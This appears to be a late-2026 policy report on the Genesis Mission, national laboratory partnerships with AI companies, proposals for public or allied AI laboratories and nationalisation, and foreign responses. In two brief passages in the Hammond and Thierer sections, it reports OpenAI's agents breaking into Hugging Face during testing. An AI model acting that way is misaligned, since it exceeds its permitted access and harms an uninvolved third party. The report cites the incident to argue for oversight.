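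Japan became the mission's first foreign partner in June 2026. Scientists from the two countries will form joint teams, which will first work on laboratory systems that combine AI and robots, according to the Potomac Officers Club, which organises events for government contractors. CoinGeek, citing the news agency UPI, says the Japanese government will provide $500 million. If the United States pays the rest, its share would average $100 million a year, which Congress would have to keep appropriating.

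The $2.4 billion figure for compute is the hardest to support. In July the Department of Energy (2026) put all partner commitments at more than $800 million, which includes access to models, scientific expertise and some direct funding as well as compute. Unless the partners have roughly tripled their pledges since then, $2.4 billion is too high. The value of in-kind support is also uncertain, because a company may value donated computing time at the price it would charge a customer rather than at its own cost.

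Some researchers worry that Genesis is taking money from other science. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, an interview with Zhang (2026), Gil disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. The administration's budget request points towards such a shift, however. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) requests $7.14 billion for the Office of Science, down 13% from $8.25 billion, and would cut biological and environmental research by more than half. But the request for all the offices under Gil rises slightly, to $8.38 billion, according to the House Science Committee's *An Overview of the Department of Energy's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*. About $1.2 billion would therefore go to his other offices, including one for AI and quantum computing that manages the Genesis supercomputer partnerships. The request would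 favour AI over much of basic science, but it does not show that anyone diverted money Congress had already granted.

LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that an executive order cannot create funding or legal authority. A later president could also revoke this one. Gil wants Congress to put the mission into law and appropriate more money for research, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Senators from both parties discussed such a law at the July summit.

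### OpenAI's models on a Los Alamos supercomputer

The best-known use of a company's model at a weapons laboratory predates Genesis. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to install o1, or a related model, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists there and at Livermore and Sandia. The wider agreement covered about 15,000 scientists across the national laboratories, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Planned uses included protecting the power grid from cyberattack, finding treatments for disease and securing nuclear materials.

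OpenAI normally keeps its weights on its own servers, but the laboratory's machine, Venado, has to hold a copy to run the model. OpenAI presumably still owns the model and licenses its use, but it no longer has sole physical custody of the weights.

The model processes whatever researchers type and any documents, code or simulation results they give it. As with Claude at the Pentagon, using the model does not by itself change its weights, so any secrets in this material are not permanently stored in them. If the laboratory later trained the model on weapons data, the new weights could contain classified information, and the laboratory could not simply return them.

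How much OpenAI learns from the laboratories' use of its model depends on the network and the contract. On a closed network, prompts and answers are not automatically sent back to the company, and secrecy law bars it from putting classified data into a commercial model. But OpenAI said that staff with security clearances would review some uses and advise on safety. They could find out which tasks the model does badly, and the company could use that to improve later models without taking any laboratory data. The reviewers also give OpenAI some view of how the laboratories use its model, which Anthropic lacked once the Pentagon had installed Claude.

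Relying on a company's model also exposes the laboratories to political disputes. Broadband Breakfast listed Anthropic among the Genesis partners on 27 February 2026, the same day Trump ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. NNSA then issued stop-work orders.

### The security risks of partnership

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, sees benefits in these partnerships but warns that they give spies and hackers more ways in. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that the laboratories keep classified weapons systems on closed networks, but that the work around those systems, such as preparing data, training models and sharing files with partners, often happens on less restricted ones. Someone who broke in to steal a company's AI might also find information related to nuclear weapons.

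Attackers also tend to choose the weakest target, so if the laboratories share data with dozens of companies and universities, they can target the partner with the poorest security instead of a weapons laboratory. CSIS cites Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to take sensitive data. CSIS recommends strictly checking the identity of anyone who uses the laboratories' shared scientific cloud and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

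CSIS also worries about escalation, because American officials might mistake commercial theft for spying on the nuclear arsenal and retaliate more harshly than they otherwise would. It adds that the prospect of such a response might deter some thieves. Escalation is a more speculative risk than theft, because it requires both a break-in and a serious misjudgement by officials.

CSIS says researchers at Sandia are developing AI for threat detection and decision support in settings connected with nuclear command and control. A false warning in such a system could be more serious than a stolen file, even if people made every decision.

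In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil says the Genesis teams have tested their defences from the start, using the most powerful AI available both to attack the platform and to defend it. This is sensible given what frontier models can now do to weakly defended networks, but it protects only the department's own systems, and attackers could still find it easier to get in through a partner company's cloud account.

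### What the laboratories lack

The laboratories have decades of experience with supercomputers but far fewer AI chips than the leading companies. El Capitan, Livermore's flagship machine, has about 44,000. Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, had roughly 200,000 chips of similar power by mid-2025, and companies have built larger sites since. In October 2025 Nvidia announced plans for two machines at Argonne, a national laboratory near Chicago. Equinox would have 10,000 chips, and Solstice would have 100,000, about half as many as Colossus had by mid-2025.

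El Capitan could still train a large model. Each of its chips is rated at just under 10^15 operations a second for the arithmetic used in AI training. If the whole machine worked on one model at a third of its rated speed, it would reach the 2023 reporting threshold of 10^26 operations in about 80 days. The leading AI companies now have several times that capacity and replace their best models every few months. Livermore would also struggle to spare El Capitan for 80 days, because it uses the machine mainly to simulate nuclear weapons.

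The funding gap is even bigger. The Office of Science's computing programme received $1.12 billion for fiscal 2026. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion on AI infrastructure that year, almost 600 times as much. NNSA has a separate computing budget, but adding it would barely change the comparison. According to Broadband Breakfast, the faster research that Gil hopes for will require access to the AI supercomputers of Silicon Valley's largest companies.

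The laboratories have data that companies cannot get elsewhere. They hold decades of experimental results, and their simulations of materials and nuclear reactions can produce more data. CSIS argues that this matters because AI companies are running short of high-quality training data. But much of the existing data is raw or unstructured, so scientists have to prepare it before using it to train a model.

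### What Los Alamos wants to build

Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* calls for "sustained investment" in the laboratory's capabilities. It proposes using the laboratory's data, including results from weapons tests, to build "frontier-class" models for defence and research. The laboratory says these models could speed up the design, testing and production of weapons. It also wants to evaluate the safety of AI systems and obtain new AI supercomputers, and it has set up a National Security AI Office to coordinate the work.

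The document is a short appeal for support that lists a government-affairs adviser as the contact. It gives no cost, timetable or definition of "frontier-class". If the laboratory means a general model as capable as the best from OpenAI or Google, it has far too little equipment. Venado has about 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor-and-AI chips, while Colossus had roughly 80 times as many chips in 2025.

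A specialised model is a more realistic aim. Los Alamos could take a company's model, or one with open weights, and train it further on weapons data, which needs much less compute than training one from scratch. The result might be better than any commercial model at weapons physics but worse at most other things. In its budget request, the Department of Energy sets out a similar aim of building frontier models "for science and energy".

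Los Alamos would still depend on the companies for general models after specialising one. Each time a better general model appeared, the laboratory would have to obtain it and repeat the training, or keep using an older one. The specialised model would probably be classified, so nobody could sell it to the public, and taxpayers would have to pay the whole cost of adapting and running it.

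## Proposals for a public-private AI laboratory

Los Alamos wants to adapt models that companies have already trained. More ambitious proposals would have the US government and AI companies build or study frontier models together in a public-private AI laboratory. By early December 2026, no government appeared to have adopted any of these proposals. They differ over who would own, run and fund the laboratory, who would hold the model weights, and whether companies could keep training and selling frontier models.

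People have used the name "Manhattan Project" for several quite different plans: a merger of the leading companies under government control, a programme of contracts with those companies, and a set of secure data centres for safety research.

### A government project to build AGI

The best-known version of this idea is a forecast in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published in June 2024. Its chapter "The Project" predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be leading the effort to build AI far more capable than people. Aschenbrenner thought that a start-up could not protect the model's weights from Chinese spies, and that no private company should control the military power such a system would bring.

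He expected Washington to move slowly and then very fast, as governments did with Covid-19 in early 2020. By 2026 or 2027, people in the Pentagon and Congress would be asking whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The leading AI companies and cloud providers would then form a joint venture with the government, perhaps through defence contracts. They would join more or less voluntarily, much as they had accepted the White House's safety commitments in 2023. Congress would have to be involved because the project would cost trillions of dollars. Finally, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and start work on an enormous new computing cluster.

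Aschenbrenner compared the likely relationship between the government and AI companies to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, so shareholders might keep their companies while the state took charge of the work. The model weights would stay inside the project. Private firms could develop civilian uses later, but the leading Western companies would no longer compete with each other to build the most advanced AI.

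Hegseth's threat against Anthropic and the June export controls fit the early part of the path Aschenbrenner forecast. Yet the companies still train their models separately, and the September accord did not ask them to merge. The word "voluntarily" may be the weakest part of the forecast, since Anthropic filed lawsuits over two clauses in a fairly small contract. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in March that nationalisation did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory", though he wanted a close partnership with governments, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Aschenbrenner's deadline has not passed, so he could still be right.

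In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, asked Congress to set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. It said Congress should let the executive branch sign broad, multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and should provide the money. It also said the defence secretary should give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system for defence orders, so that manufacturers would fill the programme's orders before anyone else's.

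The recommendation is for a purchasing programme, despite its name. It does not describe a government site or a merger, and it does not settle who would hold the model weights or what the companies could sell. Companies could keep developing AI in competition with each other, although a DX rating might divert chips and electrical equipment from those outside the programme. The case for federal funding has also weakened since 2024, because technology companies are already paying for enormous data centres themselves. A federal programme would mainly add priority for scarce supplies and more government control over the result.

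### An allied partnership

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading Western companies. The allies might include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The companies might include AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, the chip designer Nvidia, and TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes most of the best chips.

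People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory. Belfield thinks the comparison is misleading because CERN does little work of military value and has been able to include rival states. He prefers a comparison with the F-35 fighter, which Lockheed Martin builds under an American-led programme. Allies help fund the aircraft, and their contributions affect how early they get it, how much technology they receive and which contracts their firms can bid for. He admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns.

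The American government would make the final decisions. Allies and companies would expect to be consulted, and could withdraw if they disagreed strongly enough. The computing clusters would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Governments would borrow most of their share of the funding, while companies and large investors would contribute because they expected to profit.

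Belfield proposes two ways to share a finished model. The partnership could keep the weights and let people in member countries use the model over the internet, or it could send the weights to licensed companies and agencies in each country, which would adapt the model and sell access to it. He likens the second arrangement to an enrichment plant supplying uranium to power stations. Inspectors would have to check that licence holders had not copied the weights or trained the model to do something dangerous.

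The partnership would begin with a pilot. Companies have usually bought each generation of chips before its release, so governments would commit to buying the next generation in advance, build a cluster and train a single frontier model under strict safety testing. They would consider building a larger cluster only if the pilot went well. Belfield expects a decision on expansion every year or two, so members would not have to commit everything at the start.

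If the partnership kept succeeding, it would absorb its competitors through chip sales. Manufacturers would sell their most advanced chips to the partnership first, perhaps exclusively for a period. Once it moved on to newer chips, it could pass the old ones to licensed firms. Other companies would still be allowed to train their own frontier models, but they would have trouble doing so without the best chips, which could have much the same effect as a ban. Belfield acknowledges that the arrangement might reduce about four frontier projects to one, with more bureaucracy and fewer competing approaches.

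He rejects a purely state-run project mainly because he thinks the United States could not carry it out. Buying the companies at market price would cost trillions of dollars, and seizing them would provoke fierce legal and political opposition. The government has had little experience of large nationalisations in recent decades. AI companies also pay staff partly in shares, so a takeover that wiped out those shares would alienate the staff the project needed. He adds that the technology sector makes up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that no government would want to cause a market crash.

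Belfield also thinks a project with several members would be less dangerous. A president could order a national project to start a training run in secret, but it would be harder to hide one from a dozen governments and companies. Rival states would therefore have less reason to fear a surprise attack, and the partnership could share some of its safety evidence with them. He ranks private, national and allied projects on seven qualities:

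| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Secure from theft | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Safe | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Avoids a race | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Peaceful | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Hard to misuse | 2nd | 3rd | 1st |
| Feasible | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |

The rankings are his judgements, and they don't show how large the differences are. An allied project that ranks best on five qualities would still be worth little if it were never built.

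Two developments since Belfield wrote make the proposed laboratory look less feasible. He expected frontier clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which he thought would mean "betting the company" even for the biggest firms. Those firms are now spending on that scale, so they need public partners less. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, in a letter to Anthropic, treated British and Canadian users like any other foreigners, although Belfield had counted both countries among America's most trusted intelligence partners.

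Allies have some bargaining power because the Netherlands makes the machines that produce advanced chips and Taiwan makes the chips. In principle they could support a project without the United States, but Belfield doubts they would, because East Asian countries rely on American military protection. Japan's agreement to join the Genesis Mission is a more encouraging precedent, though it covers scientific research and involves a tiny fraction of the money.

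### Laboratories that would mainly study models

A laboratory that studied companies' models would be much cheaper than one that built its own. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) for the Commerce Department. The center would measure what models can do, look for security flaws, help write international standards, and advise on which models or chips need export controls. It would experiment mostly on models that others had trained and train only smaller ones itself.

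Pay is the main reason for using a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). New PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the maximum salary for most federal employees, and senior researchers earn at least five times that maximum. An FFRDC's operator can pay more than the government because it hires outside the civil service. It probably still could not match the companies' salaries, so the proposal relies on attracting people who want to publish their work or serve the public.

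The department would pay a non-profit or a university to run the centre under renewable agreements of up to five years. A small version, with a few dozen staff, might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the proposal cites the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million.

The department's existing testing body, CAISI, would help oversee the centre. CAISI's experts could judge the centre's work, and staff could move between the two. Companies would keep their model weights and continue to sell their models. The centre would still need access to closed models for its most useful work, and this would require the companies' consent unless Congress compelled them to provide it.

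The plan's weak point is speed. Recent FFRDCs took about 18 months to set up after the first official notice, long enough for companies to replace their best models several times. The small version could start sooner. The centre's purposes also conflict, because it would both promote American AI exports and look for dangerous faults in American models. Researchers who found a serious flaw might face pressure to downplay it, although an independent operator and the freedom to publish would give them some protection.

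Such a centre would have been useful in June 2026, when nobody independent of Anthropic and the government published an assessment of the Amazon researchers' finding. A laboratory with its own staff and access to the model could have repeated the test within days. Its report might not have changed the Commerce Department's mind, but Congress and the public would have had an independent assessment to rely on instead of only the two sides' competing accounts.

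Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, proposed a laboratory devoted to AI safety in a May 2023 Politico essay, "We Need a Manhattan Project for AI Safety". It would have government-owned data centres cut off from the internet and probably overseen by the Department of Energy. The leading companies would disclose their plans in confidence and work together on safety research, and would have to train and test risky models inside the secure facilities. Outside scientists could study large models there, and government agencies could train their own.

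Hammond's plan would let private development continue but move the riskiest part onto government property. Companies could presumably still sell models that passed their tests. The plan addresses a weakness in American pre-release review, which usually begins after the company has trained the model. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own testing, so secure facilities might have helped. But each company now has enough computing hardware to fill many data centres, so the government would have to build on the same scale or restrict the rule to a few especially dangerous runs. The companies would also have to trust the government, and each other, with their most valuable secrets.

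The same year, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a stricter plan in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. A consortium of governments would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else. The consortium would concentrate on safety and share the benefits among its members, while companies could keep building AI for narrower tasks. This would end the race between companies only if every country able to train a frontier model joined or complied with the moratorium. The three researchers did not address the politics of creating the consortium, which is the hardest part.

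### Publicly built AI

The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, wants the government to be able to build AI without depending on private companies. Its September 2024 paper, *The National Security Case for Public AI*, recommends publicly owned data centres, datasets and models, run by government employees. Private companies could continue to operate, under rules like those for electricity companies or railways. These rules might require companies to serve all customers on equal terms, or stop one firm from controlling the chips, the cloud and the models together.

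The paper argues that a contractor might withhold an essential service because its leaders disagree with government policy. It cites Elon Musk's control of Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine has used in its war with Russia. A government with its own AI could also judge suppliers' claims better, bargain for lower prices, and work on problems such as poverty without having to earn a return.

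Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked in both government and industry, thinks the plan fails for lack of staff. The paper's proposal relies on "affordable mission-driven staff" to build these systems, but Lockwood argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* that no such workforce exists. People with the right skills can leave for companies that pay far more. He argues that a bigger budget would not be enough to keep them, because they also want a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best performers.

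He also objects that most of the money for public AI would go on copying data centres and models that companies already have, and only a small part on new public services. He adds that the paper overlooks a partnership that works, in which the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation have obtained some of the world's best supercomputers through contractors. Much of the software for training AI is also open-source, so the government can use and improve it without building everything itself.

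The staffing objection is convincing against a laboratory of civil servants, but less so against the Federation of American Scientists' plan, which would use an outside operator to narrow the pay gap with industry. The weapons laboratories have kept skilled physicists this way for eighty years, though they did not have to compete with a large commercial market for experts in warhead design.

Lockwood's argument was weaker when he doubted that a supplier would ever withhold a product over a political disagreement and asked when a major technology firm had done so. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon less than two years later is a partial example, since the company refused two uses but did not cut off the models already installed. The Pentagon's quick move to competitors also suggests that having several suppliers gives much of the protection of a public model for far less money.

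### Taking over the companies

Nationalisation would transfer existing companies to the state instead of creating a laboratory beside them. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a tax, paid in stock, that would give the public half of each large AI company. That spring, Trump administration officials had held early talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about taking shares or part of their profits, as Adam Thierer describes in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026).

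Fortune (2026) was sceptical of both ideas. Most of the companies were losing tens of billions of dollars a year, so a government stake could become a bailout. Anthropic was a partial exception, as it expected its first profitable quarter. Under Sanders's tax, the government would at least get the shares without paying for them.

Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, said that month that supporters of nationalising the companies had momentum. In September he accused OpenAI and Anthropic of welcoming government involvement to pass on their legal liabilities, such as those over copyright, according to Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026). Neither company had asked for nationalisation. Karp is not a neutral judge of their motives, because Palantir uses their models and competes with them for government business.

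In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for a complete government takeover. He starts from the companies' own warnings, such as a senior Anthropic researcher's estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years is above 10%. Outsiders cannot tell whether such statements are sincere or meant to impress investors, and Ackerman thinks either possibility is a reason to take the technology away from its owners.

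Ackerman also attacks a bill Anthropic drafted that would let regulators block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to cause any harm below those limits. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a release would not by itself make smaller harms legal. His complaint about secrecy is stronger, but the public could also learn from mandatory inspections whether the companies' warnings were justified.

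Some readers thought Ackerman wanted taxpayers to buy the companies. Three days later, in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he answered that the owners should get nothing (Ackerman, 2026). He treats this as a matter of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act.

The law is a serious obstacle to a seizure. Hegseth's threat to use the Act was much narrower and already legally doubtful. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War because Congress had not authorised it. Congress could pass a new law, but the Constitution would still require the government to pay just compensation for the private property it took. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares at a valuation near $2 trillion, according to Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*.

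Even after a lawful seizure, someone would still have to run the companies, decide which models to release and persuade researchers who had lost their shares to stay. A seizure would also give the executive branch control of the companies. If the government had owned Anthropic in February 2026, the company could not have refused the Pentagon's terms. Ackerman worries about AI companies embedding themselves in the security state, but a takeover could give the security state direct control of their models.

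In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier proposes that the government take over the two companies only if investors lose faith in them, and then return them to their original purposes. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and Anthropic's charter commits it to a public benefit. A failing company would cost little to buy, and its staff might welcome a rescue. But the government could also inherit its spending commitments. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the next decade, about 80% of which it cannot cancel.

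Thierer, who writes for the free-market think tank R Street, opposes every version. He uses "soft nationalisation" more narrowly than most people, to mean government shareholdings and profit-sharing. He argues that nobody knows in advance which designs or products will work, and that competing companies find out by trying different ones. If the government owned part of an AI company, he says, officials would start choosing which firms and uses deserved support. He thinks broad taxes and generally applicable regulations can deal with the public's concerns, and cites Narayanan and Kapoor's case against extraordinary intervention.

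The argument about competition is strong against a single national project, which could commit the whole country to one mistaken approach. It also applies to a government that owned half of OpenAI, since officials would profit from being lenient with it or strict with its competitors. But competition does not protect outsiders from harm. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they harmed a company that had no part in the test. Regulation could address such harm, but it would have to cover companies' internal work before they released a model, which is more intrusive than many opponents of state control would like.

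Congress could get most of the main benefits of state ownership without owning a laboratory. It could tax profits to give the public a share, require inspections by law, and pay for several suppliers so that the armed forces did not depend on one. Ownership adds a way to remove the commercial pressure to release models quickly, but a state that believed it was racing China might replace that with pressure of its own. Ownership therefore looks most useful if a government has already decided to slow down and finds that companies will not obey its rules.

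### What governments have adopted

The Genesis Mission comes closest to an adopted plan. It brings companies into public research but does not change their ownership or combine their frontier training. In autumn 2026, companies including AMD, OpenAI and Anthropic promised it more than $1 billion, according to 72news.ru's *Белый дом объявил о более чем 1 млрд долларов для миссии Genesis* (2026), which cites an Axios story. Even if this money is in addition to the earlier pledges, the total is less than the $2.4 billion that some supporters cite.

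The White House has assigned its new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and the government's dealings with companies and the public. The announcement, quoted in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), does not mention a laboratory. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, is one of the force's four leaders. The force's upcoming report could recommend a laboratory, but building one would require money from Congress.

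Congress has been considering other measures, and politicians seem more interested in rules for companies than in a new public institution. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that in October two House Democrats previewed a bill for a standard-setting agency with an emergency switch to shut down models. Senator Maria Cantwell called for constant oversight by the government and independent experts. Sanders, who had proposed public ownership in June, was now backing a ban on superintelligence. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the elections, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require audits when companies use AI to build its successors.

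Some newer proposals also avoid taking ownership of the companies. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) suggests a second White House accord in which each company would use at least 75% of its compute to serve users instead of improving its own models. The first accord's outside evaluators would check compliance, and the Genesis Mission would concentrate on curing cancer. However, a company could meet the target by selling more chatbot subscriptions without helping cancer researchers, and it could label some of its own research as customer service.

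isolarii's *Plan for Public Intelligence* (2026) would build public AI infrastructure around a reinvented public university. The November framework that would have the national laboratories help set hazard levels is closer to current policy, because those laboratories already exist and have staff with security clearances. Of the proposals for a new institution, the Commerce Department's FFRDC is the easiest to adopt. It would need a few tens of millions of dollars a year and would leave the companies' property alone.

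| Proposal | Who owns it | Who runs it | Who pays | Who holds the weights | Companies' commercial rights | Other frontier development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The Project" | Joint venture under state control | Government and company researchers | Congress and companies, in shares left open | The secure project | Civilian uses later | Leading Western companies merge into it |
| China commission's programme | Left open | Companies under contract | Congress | Left open | Left open | Continues, with lower priority for supplies |
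| Allied partnership | Governments and companies jointly | US government leads, with company partners | Allies, companies and investors | The partnership, perhaps also licensed bodies | Yes, under licence | Continues at first; chip sales may later end it |
| National AI Laboratory | Commerce sponsors it | Non-profit or university | Congress | Developers keep theirs | Unchanged | Continues |
| Hammond's safety laboratory | Government | Probably the Department of Energy, with companies | Presumably taxpayers | Left open | Presumably kept | Continues, but risky training moves inside |
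| MAGIC | Member governments | The consortium | Member governments | The consortium | Narrower AI only | Banned |
| Vanderbilt's public AI | Government | Government employees | Taxpayers | Government, for its own models | Kept, under utility-style rules | Continues |
| Sanders's half share | Public and private shareholders | Presumably the companies' managers | Companies, through a tax paid in stock | The companies | Kept, with profits shared | Continues |
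| Ackerman's confiscation | Government | Left open | Taxpayers, with nothing for former owners | Government | Former owners lose them | Left open |

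## How other governments have responded

China is the only country besides the United States with several companies near the frontier. Its government directs them much more closely than the American government directs OpenAI or Google, but the best Chinese models still come from competing private companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Britain mainly tests American models, and the European Union mainly pays for shared computers. In June 2026 America's allies learned that the Commerce Department could cut them off from a leading model overnight, and some people now want these countries to build their own models.

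### How the Chinese state directs private companies

Since August 2023, Chinese companies have needed official approval before offering a chatbot to the public. They must register the service with the internet regulator and pass a security assessment, which deals largely with political content. The American early-access scheme is voluntary and covers only cyber capability.

The Chinese state also runs laboratories that train models. In 2021 the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and Huawei trained a large language model on Huawei's chips. The same year the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released Wu Dao 2.0, which had ten times as many weights as GPT-3, though it used only some of them for any one answer. Private companies have since overtaken both institutions, partly with the same researchers. Tang Jie, who led Wu Dao, is a founder of the AI company Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who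 also worked on Wu Dao, founded Moonshot AI.

The Chinese Academy of Sciences unveiled ScienceOne, a model for scientific research, in 2025. *AI-for-Science* calls it "a warning sign and a call to action". Stewart and Maykish wrote the paper for the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American group that wanted a rival programme at the Department of Energy's laboratories, so they had a reason to make ScienceOne sound formidable. The academy's published base models are versions of open-weight models from Alibaba and DeepSeek, further trained on scientific material, so China's state scientists, like America's, apparently rely on companies for general models. Los Alamos could adapt a general model in the same way.

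Chinese state investment in AI is large, but private companies spend more. In January 2025 state investors set up an AI fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion), roughly 15% of what Alibaba alone planned to spend over three years. City governments also buy stakes in companies, as Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu did with Zhipu in March 2025. Much more public money goes into chips. The national semiconductor fund raised 344 billion yuan ($47 billion) in its third round in 2024.

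The Chinese government wants companies to use domestic chips even if that slows their work. In 2025 regulators discouraged large companies from buying the chips Nvidia designed for China, and officials told state-funded data centres to use domestic ones. The United States has since relaxed its controls on one of Nvidia's better chips, the H200, according to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. But according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s and were trying to build their own chips. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips. He has an interest in saying so, but the weak orders are consistent with a policy of accepting worse chips to become independent of American suppliers.

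Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. On 16 November the US Commerce Department restricted this remote access, and two Chinese ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The department acted although Congress had not passed the Remote Access Security Act, the bill meant to give it that power.

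Military-civil fusion, China's policy of sharing technology between the civilian and military sectors, became a national strategy in 2015. Much of it is ordinary procurement, in which the armed forces and state arms makers buy from universities and private companies as well as traditional suppliers. In February 2025, the state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle that used DeepSeek's AI. DeepSeek publishes its model weights under a licence that lets anyone use them, so Norinco did not need the company's agreement. A Chinese developer that wanted to impose limits like Anthropic's would have to keep its weights private, and it would still be subject to a 2017 law that requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work.

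### Is there a Chinese state project to build AGI?

China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030, and it openly funds research on general AI. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory, opened in 2020. Its director, Song-Chun Zhu, doubts that large language models will lead to general AI, so the institute studies agents that learn from much less data. It has not produced a competitor to ChatGPT.

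China's national policy puts more weight on getting people to use AI than on sprinting to AGI. A plan from August 2025 aims for 70% adoption of AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets resemble what Jeffrey Ding calls a "diffusion marathon".

The best-documented Chinese effort that people compare to the Manhattan Project is in chipmaking. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government programme, with Huawei coordinating companies and research institutes, had built a prototype of the lithography machine needed to make the most advanced chips. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip.

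A centralised Chinese project to build AGI remains conjecture. There is no good public evidence that the state has merged Chinese AI companies' research or pooled their chips, and the companies keep releasing rival models and publishing their weights. A secret project could exist alongside them, but it would need a large share of China's scarce advanced chips, and the companies would probably notice that those chips were missing. The US commission that called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024 published little evidence that China had one.

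### Britain and the European Union

British and European programmes are public and have published budgets, though some of the larger sums are ceilings or proposals.

| Programme | Money | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) | About £66 million a year | Testing frontier models |
| Britain's Sovereign AI Unit | Up to £500 million | Backing British companies and research |
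| EU "AI factories" | About €10 billion, 2021–2027 | EU had chosen 19 sites by October 2025 |
| EU "AI gigafactories" | €20 billion proposed | None appears to be running |
| RAISE, an EU network for AI in science | €107 million | Pilot began in November 2025 |

AISI gets models before release because companies agree to provide them. It can publish what it finds and warn ministers, but it has no legal power to demand a model or stop a release. The arrangement has given Britain unusually good information, including the cyberattack results for Claude Mythos Preview, for very little money. But it did not guarantee Britain access to the models. AISI helped test the safeguards on Claude Fable 5 before its launch, and three days after the launch British users lost the model along with everyone else. Britain had also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these did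 not bind the companies, let alone the US government.

The Sovereign AI Unit is meant to give Britain some AI capability of its own. It invests in British companies and helps them get data and time on public supercomputers. One of its first projects, OpenBind, is producing data on how drugs attach to proteins, which developers can use to train models for drug discovery. The unit's whole budget is about 0.1% of what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI infrastructure in 2026, so it could not pay for a frontier model. But it could help British companies become hard to replace in a few specialities, which would give the government something to bargain with.

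The EU's AI factories give researchers and smaller companies computing time and technical help. They are attached to public supercomputers. The most powerful of these, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly an eighth as many as xAI's Colossus had in mid-2025, and it also serves climate scientists and other researchers. A gigafactory would have around 100,000 chips. When the European Commission announced the gigafactories in February 2025, it included the €20 billion for them in a €200 billion package, but private investors had pledged €150 billion of that.

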